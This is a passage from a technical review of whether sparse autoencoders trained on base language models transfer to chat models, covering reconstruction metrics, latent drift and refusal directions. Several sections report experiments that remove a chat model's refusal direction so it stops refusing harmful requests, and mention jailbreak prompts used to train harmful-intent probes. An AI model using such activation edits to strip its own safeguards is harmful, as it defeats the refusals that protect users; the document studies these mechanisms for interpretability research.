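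That test isn't very demanding, because selecting tokens where the two activations are far apart makes the distance large to begin with. If the activations have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.9, the squared distance is 20% of the squared length, so the reported ratios would correspond to errors of 6% to 14% of the squared length. That is still decent reconstruction for activations that have moved noticeably. High similarity is a good reason to expect transfer, but the SAE is worth testing before use when similarity is low.

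### A few tokens with enormous activations

The successes in the table depend on excluding some tokens. Kissane and colleagues removed every activation whose length was above a threshold, set separately for each model family at roughly 1.6 to 6.6 times the average. This removed less than 0.25% of tokens in every model. In both Gemma 1 models, every removed token was the beginning-of-sequence token, so these tokens can't account for Gemma's failure. In Mistral's chat model, 53% of the removed tokens were beginning-of-sequence tokens and 46% were newlines.

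Such tokens have a disproportionate effect because other tokens attend to them. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that activations at the first position generally had more than ten times the norm of those elsewhere. Replacing them with SAE reconstructions hurt predictions more than replacing others did, even though their relative reconstruction error was unusually low. The usual explanation is that attention heads attend to the first token when there is no useful information to retrieve from other tokens.

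Putting the extreme tokens back raises the base SAE's mean squared error on Mistral chat from 1,327 to 724,350. Assuming the same text in both tests, its error on an average extreme token must be about 330 million, some 250,000 times the error on an ordinary one. L0 rises from 126 to 170, which implies that around 20,000 of the SAE's 131,000 or so latents fire at once on each extreme token. Mistral's own chat SAE has a mean squared error of 1,054 with or without these tokens, so the failure comes from moving the SAE between models.

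When the test includes extreme tokens, the base SAE's delta loss on Mistral rises from 0.10 to 0.14, compared with 0.08 for the chat SAE, and the main claim that base SAEs transfer to chat models still holds. It does not hold for Qwen, where the base SAE's delta loss rises from 0.24 to 0.70 and its explained variance falls from 59% to −160%. The chat SAE's delta loss on Qwen stays at 0.43, so the base SAE does better than the chat SAE without the extreme tokens and much worse with them. The study supports the claim that base SAEs transfer on more than 99% of tokens, provided that the rest are handled separately.

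The same problem occurs in Gemma 2. In *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, Gemma Scope user ShayanShamsi asked why a 9B base SAE with a listed L0 of 68 fired so many more latents on the chat model. A Google employee replied that this was expected because chat models generally have activations with larger norms. In the posted output, an average of 167 latents fired per token across 83 tokens, but the first token alone had 5,245, and the average without it was 105. The larger norms may explain the rise from 68 to 105, but they don't necessarily explain the first token's count. Gemma Scope's SAEs were never trained on that position, so they could well fail there on the base model too.

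Someone who only wants to interpret ordinary tokens can leave the original activation in place wherever its length is extreme. Skipping just the first position isn't always enough. Delisle and Tan found that doing so cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The Qwen Team (2026) also excluded extremely long activations when training SAEs for newer Qwen models, and reports in *Qwen-Scope* that they occurred most often at the first token.

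### Fine-tuning the base SAE

Kissane and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the base SAEs without excluding any tokens. They trained the Mistral base SAE on another 5 million activations from the chat model, compared with the 800 million tokens used to train an SAE from scratch. For Qwen they used 2.5 million activations. They kept the original learning rate and sparsity penalty, cut the batch size from 4,096 to 256, and used text from the Pile rather than conversations. The figures below include the extreme tokens.

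| Model | SAE | L0 | Loss with SAE | Explained variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral chat | Base, unchanged | 170 | 1.84 | 32.2% | 724,350 |
| Mistral chat | Base, fine-tuned | 86 | 1.81 | 65.4% | 1,189 |
| Mistral chat | Chat, from scratch | 101 | 1.78 | 69.4% | 1,054 |
| Qwen chat | Base, unchanged | 46 | 3.69 | −160.2% | 67,934 |
| Qwen chat | Base, fine-tuned | 28 | 3.38 | 74.2% | 215 |
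| Qwen chat | Chat, from scratch | 28 | 3.42 | 76.2% | 198 |

The fine-tuned Mistral SAE performs almost as well as the one trained from scratch, while using well under 1% of the training tokens and firing fewer latents. Much of the gain comes from handling extreme tokens better. With those tokens excluded, the unchanged base SAE already had a loss of 1.80, so fine-tuning did little to improve prediction on ordinary text. It appears to have improved reconstruction there, with explained variance rising from 60.9% to 65.4% and L0 falling from 126 to 86.

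They didn't try fine-tuning on Gemma 1, where the base SAE needed it most. Even without the extreme tokens, its squared error on the chat model was 40,534, compared with 302 for the chat SAE. Fine-tuning on a few million tokens might fix that, or the base SAE might be no better a starting point than a random one. In their unlearning work, Farrell and colleagues trained a new SAE for Gemma 1 2B chat on 120 million tokens instead of fine-tuning a base SAE, although they reused a base SAE for Gemma 2.

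Good reconstruction after fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that the latents are as useful as before, and Kissane and colleagues didn't check whether people could interpret them. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives some reason for concern. It followed two model families through repeated rounds of training on their own output, and the original SAEs fitted each new generation worse than the last. Fine-tuning the SAEs removed most of the reconstruction gap, but a simple classifier limited to the few most informative latents still did worse at recognising concepts. A classifier that used all the latents did no worse, so the information was still there but less concentrated in a few latents that a person could inspect. The effect may differ in size after instruction tuning, which is a different kind of training, but the same check would be easy to run on a fine-tuned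 chat SAE.

### Transfer by layer depth

Transfer can fail in the middle of a model, as it did at layer 9 of 18 in Gemma 1. In models where transfer generally works, it is most likely to fail at the last layer. *Llama Scope* (2024) tested base SAEs at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B's chat model, using about 4,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats with ChatGPT. It found no significant rise in delta loss or L0 except at the final layer. At layer 15, splicing in the SAE raised the loss by 0.090 in the chat model and 0.162 in the base model. *Llama Scope* attributes the smaller increase to the chat task being less sensitive to errors, so it doesn't show that the SAE fits the chat model better.

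In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that fills in a sequence of masked tokens over several steps, not strictly from left to right. They trained base and chat SAEs with identical settings at six of its 28 layers, then spliced each into the chat model. At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, the two had nearly the same effect on the loss. At layer 27, the last, the base SAE did worse, and the gap was much larger when the chat model was answering instructions. In the base model, the two SAEs had similar effects on the loss across layers. This difference would make sense if instruction tuning had added directions at the last layer that were absent from the base SAE's training data, while leaving the old ones in place.

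It is reasonable to expect transfer to be worse at the final layer because that layer's output determines the next-token probabilities almost directly, and instruction tuning trains those probabilities. Later layers may partly correct an error at an earlier layer, but an error at the final layer directly affects the prediction. Neither study tested this explanation. Some of the decline may also be gradual across layers, since *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* found that its models' activations drifted further from the originals at greater depth.

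The evidence for Gemma 2 stops well before the last layer. Lieberum and colleagues went no deeper than layer 31 of 42 in the 9B model, and Yeo and colleagues no deeper than layer 16 of 26 in the 2B model. Galichin and colleagues went about three quarters of the way through both models and found that, up to that depth, switching from the base model to the chat model on the same conversations typically raised FVU by only 2% to 3% across the models they tested. Anyone who uses a base SAE deeper than that, as Upadhyaya and Sikdar did, should first splice it into the chat model and measure delta loss on that model's own responses, especially at the last layer.

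## How individual latents change between base and chat models

FVU and delta loss are averages over many tokens and latents, so a base SAE can score well on a chat model even if some of its latents have changed meaning. Each latent's decoder direction stays fixed, but fine-tuning can change when the model produces activations along that direction and how later layers respond to them.

Suppose a latent fires in the base model on news reports about burglary, and a researcher labels it "burglary news". After instruction tuning, the chat model might use the same direction for requests it is about to decline. The SAE would reconstruct both kinds of activation equally well, because it already has that direction, but the label would be wrong for the chat model.

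Summary statistics for a single latent can miss this too. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies one fixed SAE to successive checkpoints during training. It defines a latent's drift as its mean activation at the end of training minus its mean at the start, and also tracks how often the latent fires. If a latent fired on 1% of tokens both before and after training, with equal strength but on entirely different tokens, its drift would be zero and its firing rate would stay the same. The token-by-token correlation between its activations before and after training would be about −0.01, compared with 1 for an unchanged latent.

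### Correlating each latent with itself

Kutsyk and colleagues ran this kind of correlation test on their two fine-tuned models, the Python version of Gemma 1 2B and the mathematics version of Mistral-7B. They sampled 1,000 latents that fired on between one in 100,000 and one in ten tokens. For each latent, they correlated its activations in the base model with its activations in the fine-tuned model on the same text.

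The mean correlation was 0.958 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma. Yet about 10% of the Gemma latents had correlations above 0.8, even though the SAE reconstructed the Python model's activations far worse than a constant would. Average reconstruction quality therefore doesn't prove whether any particular latent has survived.

Kutsyk and colleagues warn that the 10% could be noise, and they didn't read the text on which those latents fired. Noise is a particular worry for the rarest latents because most of the paper's experiments used 256,000 tokens. A latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens would fire only two or three times in that sample.

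Firing rates also changed. The correlation between latents' log firing rates in the base and fine-tuned models was 0.94 for Mistral but 0.47 for Gemma. In the Gemma SAE, 48.1% of latents never fired on the base model in the sample, compared with 0.1% on the Python model. Most of the newly active latents fired only weakly, though. The highest activation across 100 of them was 1.1.

A second score from the same study looked much better, at 0.952 for Gemma and 0.9996 for Mistral. It compared each latent's direct effect on the next-token scores, or logits. To calculate that effect, one multiplies the latent's decoder direction d by the unembedding matrix U, which converts the final residual-stream vector into a score for every token. The test therefore correlated these two lists:

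U_base d and U_tuned d

The correlation uses the same direction d for both models, so if fine-tuning barely changes the unembedding matrix U, the correlation will be high for almost any d, including one that neither model uses. Kutsyk and colleagues added a correction to their post to make this point. A high correlation mostly shows that U hasn't changed much, and they had not checked whether the feature still pointed along d in the fine-tuned model.

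The activation correlation doesn't answer that question either, because it only tests when the encoder makes a latent fire. A latent can keep firing on the right tokens even after the feature it detects no longer aligns with its decoder direction. Because the SAE reconstructed Gemma's activations so poorly, Kutsyk and colleagues concluded that they couldn't tell which had happened.

### Similar activations or recombined concepts

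Kissane and colleagues originally took successful transfer as a sign that base and chat residual streams are "very similar". They also asked what makes a chat model refuse requests that a base model doesn't, if the streams are so similar. They left it to future work to count how many features stay the same, change, appear or disappear.

Galichin and colleagues propose an alternative called feature drift, in which fine-tuning mostly changes when and how strongly existing features activate, and chat behaviours come from new combinations of old concepts. This goes further than the reweighting hypothesis, which allows for new chat-specific features that matter little to next-token loss.

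If fine-tuning barely changes activations, the base and chat models' activations should point in almost the same direction on nearly every token, and the same latents should fire. If fine-tuning recombines existing concepts, some activations should differ substantially and activate different latents, but the base SAE should still reconstruct them. If fine-tuning adds new directions, a base SAE should miss them and do worse than a chat SAE.

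Galichin and colleagues tested base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. They trained their own SAEs at three depths in each model (layers 10, 15 and 17 in Gemma 2 2B) instead of using Gemma Scope. Each SAE had 65,536 latents and used the TopK rule to keep only the 100 strongest on each token. They trained the base SAEs on 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a collection of mostly web text, and trained chat SAEs for comparison on 0.5 billion tokens of LMSYS-Chat-1M.

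Moving from web text to conversations raised the base SAEs' FVU by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added the 2% to 3% already mentioned. The base SAEs ended up about 9% worse than the chat SAEs. Galichin and colleagues don't say whether these are relative changes or percentage points. From an FVU of 0.20, a 9% rise would be 0.018 if relative and 0.09 if in percentage points. The true gap may be larger, because the chat SAEs were trained on only a quarter as much data. Qwen's base SAEs lost very little in any setting, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversations in Qwen's pretraining data.

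To measure drift, they used the web-text tokens, roughly one in seven, on which the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. On each of these tokens, they compared the set of latents active in the base model, A, with the set active in the chat model, B:

intersection ratio = number of latents in both A and B ÷ number in A or B

The ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 across models and layers. With 100 latents active in each model, m shared latents give a ratio of m ÷ (200 − m), so the two models shared about 18 to 67 latents. Between a third and four fifths of the active latents had therefore changed, but the base SAE still reconstructed the chat activations reasonably well.

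For these tokens, that is evidence against the idea that activations barely change. For the other six-sevenths of tokens, the activations are close enough that similarity may explain most of the transfer. Both explanations could therefore be right for different tokens.

However, the overlap figures need a baseline. A small change in an activation can push latents across the cutoff for the top 100, and near-duplicate latents in a large dictionary can replace one another without a change in meaning. To estimate how much turnover to expect without drift, one could add random noise to the base activations, matching its size to the difference between the two models' activations.

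There is also evidence that tuning creates some new representations. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) copied activations between the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B while the models judged whether factual statements were true. Base-model activations almost always worked in the chat model, but chat-model activations often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues conclude that the base model's representations of knowledge still work after tuning, alongside new ones.

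The amount of drift probably depends on the kind of fine-tuning. When *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B's chat model on mathematical reasoning, activations shifted mainly in a small subset of SAE latents. This fits the high correlations that Kutsyk and colleagues found for Mistral's mathematics model. Instruction tuning covers a much wider range of behaviour than mathematical fine-tuning, so it may cause more drift.

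### The latents behind refusal

Galichin and colleagues used refusal in Gemma 2 2B as a case study, with their base SAE at layer 15. For the base and chat models separately, they ranked latents by how much more strongly each one fired on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, measured just before the response begins. Only 5 latents appeared in both models' top 64.

They then approximated the chat model's refusal direction as a weighted sum of the top latents' decoder directions, using only non-negative weights. The table gives the cosine similarity between the approximation and the refusal direction.

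| Latents used | Chosen from base activations | Chosen from chat activations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

A cosine of 0.51 means the approximation captures about 26% of the direction's squared length. That isn't much, but 64 random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space would capture less than 3% on average.

Adding the approximation built from 64 chat-chosen latents made the chat model refuse about half of 100 harmless requests, while adding the base-chosen version made it refuse fewer than 5%. When Galichin and colleagues removed the chat-chosen version from the activations, the share of responses to harmful requests that a classifier judged safe fell from 1.0 to about 0.1, as it did when they removed the full refusal direction. Removing the base-chosen version lowered the share only to about 0.7. This is their best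 evidence for drift, because every direction in the approximation came from a dictionary trained without the chat model's activations.

The comparison between the two sets of latents is less reliable. The chat-chosen latents had an advantage because the target direction also came from chat activations. The chat model also received its usual template, while the base model received only the instruction and a line break. Prompt format may therefore explain some of the difference between the two rankings.

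It is also unclear what makes up the other 74% of the refusal direction's squared length. Much of it may be spread across other base latents, since Yeo and colleagues got a cosine of 0.86 with a full base SAE reconstruction. Some of it could still be new to the chat model.

### Refusal in base models

In *Base LLMs refuse too* (September 2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues reported that base models often refuse harmful requests. They gave 100 such requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of them, compared with 90% for the matching chat models. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. These results conflict with Galichin and colleagues' later description of refusal as absent from base models.

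These rates are approximate. Kissane and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", and small differences in the prompt can greatly change what a base model writes. The 9B base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense when given Gemma's standard chat template, so they modified the template.

In Gemma and Qwen, the base and chat models seemed to share a representation of refusal. Adding the chat model's refusal direction to the base model's activations raised its refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%, and suppressing the direction nearly eliminated the base model's refusals. In LLaMA 1, however, suppressing the refusal direction didn't stop the base model from refusing. Its refusals were also short and blunt, while the chat model moralised at length.

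One possible reason is that LLaMA 1's web text predates ChatGPT, whereas the pretraining data for Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 could include refusals written by ChatGPT. Commenters on *Base LLMs refuse too* also pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. Neither explanation can fully account for the refusals, because Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, also refused 13% of the harmful requests. But if Gemma 2's base model learned from assistant-like text, Gemma 2 is a favourable case for SAE transfer, because a base SAE could learn refusal latents before any instruction tuning.

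Du and colleagues seem to contradict this. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found that the refusal directions of the base and chat models had very low cosine similarity. Adding the chat model's own direction made it refuse 100% of harmless requests, while adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%. They report that Gemma 2 9B supports the same conclusion. But the direction that separates true statements from false ones still worked well after tuning. On six datasets, a classifier trained on Llama's base activations came within four percentage points of one trained on the chat model's activations.

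The results are compatible because the two studies transferred the refusal direction in opposite ways. Kissane and colleagues moved it from the chat model to the base model, where it worked, and Du and colleagues moved it from base to chat, where it mostly didn't. One explanation is that the base model's later layers can already turn the chat model's refusal direction into a refusal, but harmful requests activate that direction only weakly in the base model. A direction calculated from the base model's activations would then contain more of other things, such as the request's topic.

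Feature drift predicts that instruction tuning strengthens the link between harmful requests and an existing direction. That would explain why the latents chosen from base activations had so little effect in Galichin's experiment. Nobody has tested this account directly, and it doesn't fit LLaMA 1. Researchers using crosscoders have also found refusal latents in Gemma 2 2B that seem specific to the chat model, so drift may be only part of the explanation.

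### Entity-recognition latents

A latent can also keep its meaning and acquire a new use. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for latents that indicate whether Gemma 2 recognises a name. They asked the 2B and 9B models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. Using Gemma Scope's base SAEs, they then scored each latent on the last token of the name:

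separation score = share of known names on which it fires − share of unknown names on which it fires

They reversed the subtraction to find latents that detect unknown names. They ranked latents by their lowest score across the four categories, so a latent that worked only for films would rank poorly. The best latents were in the middle layers. One fires on "Michael Jordan", and another on the misspelt "Michael Joordan".

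The latents also worked on song titles released after the models' training data ended. On 283 such titles, the unknown-name latent in the 2B model fired 53% of the time and the known-name latent 6%. Ferrando and colleagues also checked whether the latents were just detecting improbable tokens. Across ordinary web text, the correlation between activation and token probability was 0.07 for the known-name latent and zero for the unknown-name latent.

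They then tested the latents in the 2B chat model, which sometimes refuses questions about obscure people, citing a lack of information. Adding the unknown-name direction raised the refusal rate to almost 100% on questions about unknown names in every category. It could also make the chat model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the direction from the chat model's weights sharply reduced these refusals, while adding the known-name direction reduced them slightly. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and in Llama the known-name direction didn't reduce refusals at all.

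The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream, far outside normal operation, so the removal experiment is stronger evidence that the chat model ordinarily uses the direction. Ferrando and colleagues also found signs that the direction had a function before chat tuning. Adding the unknown-name direction made later attention heads attend less to the name, which would make facts about it harder to retrieve. In the 2B model, this effect was significantly larger than a random latent's in 9 of 10 comparisons. For the top latent in the 9B model, it was larger in only 1 of 10.

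Instruction tuning thus seems to have connected an existing signal for unfamiliar names to a new response, saying "I don't know". This can happen even if the latent still fires on the same tokens. The correlation test that Kutsyk and colleagues used would then give the latent a score near 1 and miss the change, which is in how later layers use the signal.

This decision may work differently in other chat models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) applied a base-model SAE to the Qwen3-1.7B chat model, where it explained only 50% of the variance. One latent for the opening words of refusals, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", fired on every refusal and on 49% of wrong answers. Adding its direction made a refusal opening the most likely next token on all 30 test questions, though only about a third of the completed responses were refusals. The base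 latent therefore had a specific and predictable effect in the chat model, despite the SAE's mediocre reconstruction.

Kazei found no corresponding latent for wrong answers and concludes that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default and refuses only when something triggers it. Kazei interprets the entity-recognition results as showing that Gemma 2 does the reverse, refusing by default unless it recognises the name, and attributes the difference to post-training. Ferrando's results support that interpretation only weakly, since adding the known-name direction barely reduced Gemma's refusals.

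## What training on chat data adds

Activations depend on both the model and the text it processes. The term "chat SAE" doesn't specify whether the model was tuned for chat or the text was chat data. For example, Gemma Scope's SAEs for the 9B chat model were trained on that model's activations on ordinary documents. An SAE could also be trained on a base model's activations on conversations.

### Four kinds of training data

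Most of the comparisons so far changed the model and kept the text nearly the same. The July 2024 transfer study, Lieberum and colleagues with Gemma 2 9B, and Wang and colleagues with Dream-7B all did this. Galichin and colleagues and Yeo and colleagues compared base SAEs with SAEs trained on a chat model reading conversations, so they changed both the model and the text. Some of the advantage they found must come from the text, but we can't tell how much from their comparisons.

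In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on all four combinations of model and text for Qwen 1.5 0.5B. The table classifies these and other SAEs by the model and text used to train them.

| Activations from | Text | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Documents | Most of Gemma Scope, and the base SAEs of Galichin and colleagues |
| Base model | Conversations | One of the Qwen SAEs of Kissane and colleagues |
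| Chat model | Documents | Gemma Scope's 9B chat SAEs |
| Chat model | Conversations | The chat SAEs of Galichin and colleagues, and those of McDougall and colleagues for Gemma 3 |

### The refusal direction in Qwen

Each of the four Qwen SAEs had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens at layer 13 of 24. The documents came from the Pile and the conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Kissane and colleagues wrapped both in Qwen's chat template, treating each Pile document as a user's instruction, so the training data for every SAE included template tokens. The scores below are for the two SAEs trained on the chat model.

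| SAE trained on | Tested on | L0 | Delta loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Conversations | 57 | 0.390 | 81.2% |
| The Pile | Conversations | 75 | 0.502 | 75.4% |
| The Pile | The Pile | 63 | 0.280 | 80.8% |
| Conversations | The Pile | 71 | 0.616 | 74.2% |

Each SAE does better on the kind of text it was trained on, by about six or seven points of explained variance. From these scores alone, the Pile SAE looks usable on conversations, though it does somewhat worse on them.

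It did much worse at describing refusal. Kissane and colleagues calculated the refusal direction r from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, using the activation at the last token. To get an SAE's version of it, they reconstructed both sets of activations before subtracting one average from the other. The constant b_dec cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

r̂ = m₁d₁ + m₂d₂ + …

where mᵢ is latent i's average strength on the harmful instructions minus its average on the harmless ones. They then took the k latents with the largest m, ignoring sign, and used linear regression to find the weights c that minimise

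‖r − (c₁d₁ + … + c_k d_k)‖² ÷ ‖r‖²

The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to do better than a single latent from the conversation SAE.

The conversation SAE's latents were also easier to interpret than the Pile SAE's. The two with the largest positive m fire on template tokens at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal, and the third fires at the end of harmless requests. The Pile SAE's top latent also fires on template tokens, but often at the end of the assistant's response. Its second fires on newlines, often in text about chemistry.

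The Pile SAE latent most closely aligned with the refusal direction often fires on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". Kissane and colleagues suggest that the Pile contains plenty of text about harm but few harmful requests, so an SAE with about 32,000 latents learns one for harm in general and none for harmful requests. The Pile SAE's training data included the template tokens, but rarely after a request that a chat model would refuse.

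They also tested whether these latents affect behaviour. From each SAE, they took the latent closest to the refusal direction. They then removed its decoder direction from every layer and token position while the chat model responded to 100 harmful instructions. Removing the conversation latent prevented more refusals than removing the Pile latent, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself. They read some responses to check that the chat model still worked, but didn't score the responses for safety or measure the model's general ability.

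### Whether the text or the model matters more

Kissane and colleagues also ran the chat model's refusal direction through the SAEs trained on the base model. For this direction, the text an SAE was trained on mattered more than which model it was trained on. The base-model SAE trained on conversations reconstructed the direction more faithfully than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile, and it had a latent closer to the direction than any latent in the chat-model SAE.

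For explained variance, by contrast, the model appears to matter more than the text. In the July study, using the base SAE instead of the chat SAE at the same layer of the same chat model lowered explained variance on the Pile by 17 points, compared with the six or seven points lost by changing the text. The two studies used different SAEs and slightly different tests, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Still, it makes sense to match the model first when choosing an SAE by explained variance, though matching the text is better for studying refusal.

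An SAE trained only on users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE, so the training conversations didn't need to include answers. This makes sense because the refusal direction is calculated from instructions. To capture concepts that are active while a chat model writes its answer, an SAE may need responses in its training text, preferably from that same model. The responses in LMSYS-Chat-1M came from many other models.

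Gemma 2 shows some sign of the same problem. Krzyzanowski first noticed it in the 2B model, where the refusal direction was spread over many latents of a Gemma Scope SAE. This fits the poor approximation that Galichin and colleagues later got from 64 latents of their own base SAE.

Training an SAE on the base model's activations on conversations may not work as well for Gemma 2 as it did for Qwen. Gemma 2's 9B base model performs poorly with the standard chat template, so its activations on templated conversations may poorly approximate the chat model's. The ranking probably doesn't hold for Gemma 1, given how badly its base SAE failed on the chat model. The Qwen result also comes from one small model, with one SAE per combination.

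### Detecting harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more practical test, using layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B chat. They wanted a classifier that recognises harmful requests, even when the prompt includes a successful jailbreak (wording designed to get past a model's refusals).

The standard tool for this is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, with weights learned from labelled examples. An SAE probe instead uses the strengths of one or a few latents. Smith and colleagues expected the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts because it is less able to fit accidental patterns in the training examples.

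The training set contained 4,046 prompts, with harmful ones from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. Some harmful prompts were given jailbreaks, and others were turned into harmless tasks that still contained alarming text, such as counting the words in a dangerous request. Another 3,850 prompts came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and rewrites that weren't in the training set.

They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit even the training prompts. A probe on about 20 latents fit them and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.

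Smith and colleagues suspected that the SAE probes did worse than the linear probe because of the SAEs' training text, since Gemma Scope's 9B chat SAEs had not been trained on a chat model's responses. They trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data and also fine-tuned the existing ones on it. Both methods helped by about the same amount, and fine-tuning closed roughly half the gap between the SAE probes and the linear probe.

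Fine-tuning the SAEs helped less in a second test. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions to check whether the information survives at all, regardless of how many latents carry it. On unfamiliar prompts, these probes scored lower than a probe on the original activations, by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning therefore recovered less than a fifth of the performance lost in reconstruction. It seems to have helped more by concentrating information about harmful intent in fewer latents than by restoring missing information.

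The rest of the gap probably has little to do with base models or web text. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. If so, even an ideal SAE would need many latents to express it. SAE probes also do poorly on other tasks. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested whether Gemma 2 SAE latents could identify answerable questions. Linear probes outperformed the latents within each domain, and the latents transferred inconsistently to new domains.

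The SAEs did help to find a fault in the data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts was a question-mark detector, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues corrected this before the comparison, and the correction probably helped the linear probe too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods spotted such accidental patterns about as well.

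### Ways to train on chat data

Smith and colleagues tried several versions of fine-tuning. They started from base SAEs or from the 9B chat SAEs, reset some latents to random values so those latents could learn new concepts, and added the probe's own prompts to the training text. None of these changes made a clear difference to the probes, as long as the training text included chat responses.

Starting from a base SAE gave slightly better automated interpretability scores than starting from a chat SAE, as long as no latents were reset. They recommend fine-tuning an SAE trained on pretraining text on a small amount of chat data. A base SAE is therefore worth keeping as a starting point even when it isn't good enough to use unchanged.

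Gemma Scope 2 follows this approach. Google DeepMind (2025) released it on 19 December, with separate SAEs for the base and chat versions of all five sizes of Gemma 3 (270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B). The SAEs cover attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream at every layer, in dictionaries of 16K and 262K latents. At four depths in each model, residual-stream dictionaries have up to 1 million latents. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream SAEs with 262K latents and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most people looking for latents behind a particular behaviour.

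To train the chat SAEs, McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant, two public collections of conversations, and had the Gemma models write the responses. They report that starting from base SAEs speeds up training and makes the two sets of SAEs directly comparable. But they ran most of their evaluations on pretraining text, and the release includes no test of the base SAEs on the chat models, so it doesn't show how much the extra training helped.

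Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, changed how the training text is divided up. SAE trainers usually join documents together and cut the result into blocks of equal length, so a token can attend to an unrelated document earlier in its block. Li and colleagues instead ran each conversation through the model separately. They compared three methods on seven Llama and Qwen chat models, using about 41 million tokens each time:

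- blocks of text from the Pile
- blocks of conversations
- separate conversations

All the activations came from chat models, so the comparison doesn't include a base SAE, but it shows what a chat SAE misses when trained on web text. At layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B, the mean squared error of the ReLU SAEs on special tokens, such as those that mark turns, was 36.7 after training on the Pile, 2.8 after training on blocks of conversations and 1.6 after training on separate conversations. Across all tokens, the errors were 4.0, 2.8 and 2.6. Most of the gain here came from switching from the Pile to conversations in either form, and it was concentrated on the special tokens.

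In other models, separating the conversations mattered more. Splicing an SAE into Qwen2.5-3B raised the loss by 46% when the SAE was trained on the Pile and by 41% when it was trained on blocks of conversations, but changed it by less than 0.2% when it was trained on separate conversations. In Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-4o judged that 7.0% of latents had a clear meaning with the Pile, 10.2% with blocks of conversations and 21.1% with separate conversations.

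Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing interference from unrelated text. Another possible cause is the first position in the sequence, where activations are often very large. Every separate conversation starts at that position, including every test conversation, but training on blocks of 2,048 tokens includes it only once per block. Li and colleagues also list the errors without L0, so some of the SAEs may have scored better by using more latents.

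### When a base dictionary is good enough

A base dictionary works best for concepts that are common in ordinary text and still matter after chat tuning. The entity-recognition latents of Ferrando and colleagues and the biology latents of Farrell and colleagues both represent such concepts. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* also used Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 2B chat, to study how a prompt gives rise to the refusal direction. A base dictionary is more promising for this than for describing refusal itself, because web text contains many of the topics that lead to refusals.

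A base-model SAE with a larger dictionary may capture a wider range of chat behavior. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained an SAE on the GPT-4o base model's activations on pretraining documents, then applied it to conversations with chat-tuned versions. It did this to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model misbehave more widely. The SAE had 2.1 million latents, 64 times as many as the Qwen SAEs, so it could represent more concepts that are rare in its training text. Kissane and colleagues proposed testing whether size alone solves the refusal problem, using Gemma Scope's 9B base SAEs with up to 1 million latents.

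A base SAE is poorly suited to describing concepts with a few latents if those concepts occur mainly in conversations, especially at template tokens. A researcher can check a particular concept with little compute by calculating its direction from chat activations and counting the base latents needed to approximate it. If it takes dozens, the obvious next step is to fine-tune the SAE on the chat model's own responses. For a task such as flagging harmful prompts, a linear probe takes less compute than either SAE and, on current evidence, is more accurate.

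A latent that appears only after fine-tuning the SAE on conversations may represent a concept that chat tuning created, or one that the base model also represents but that rarely appeared in the SAE's original training text. Telling these apart requires running both models on the same text.

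## Crosscoders and the first comparison of Gemma 2 2B base and chat

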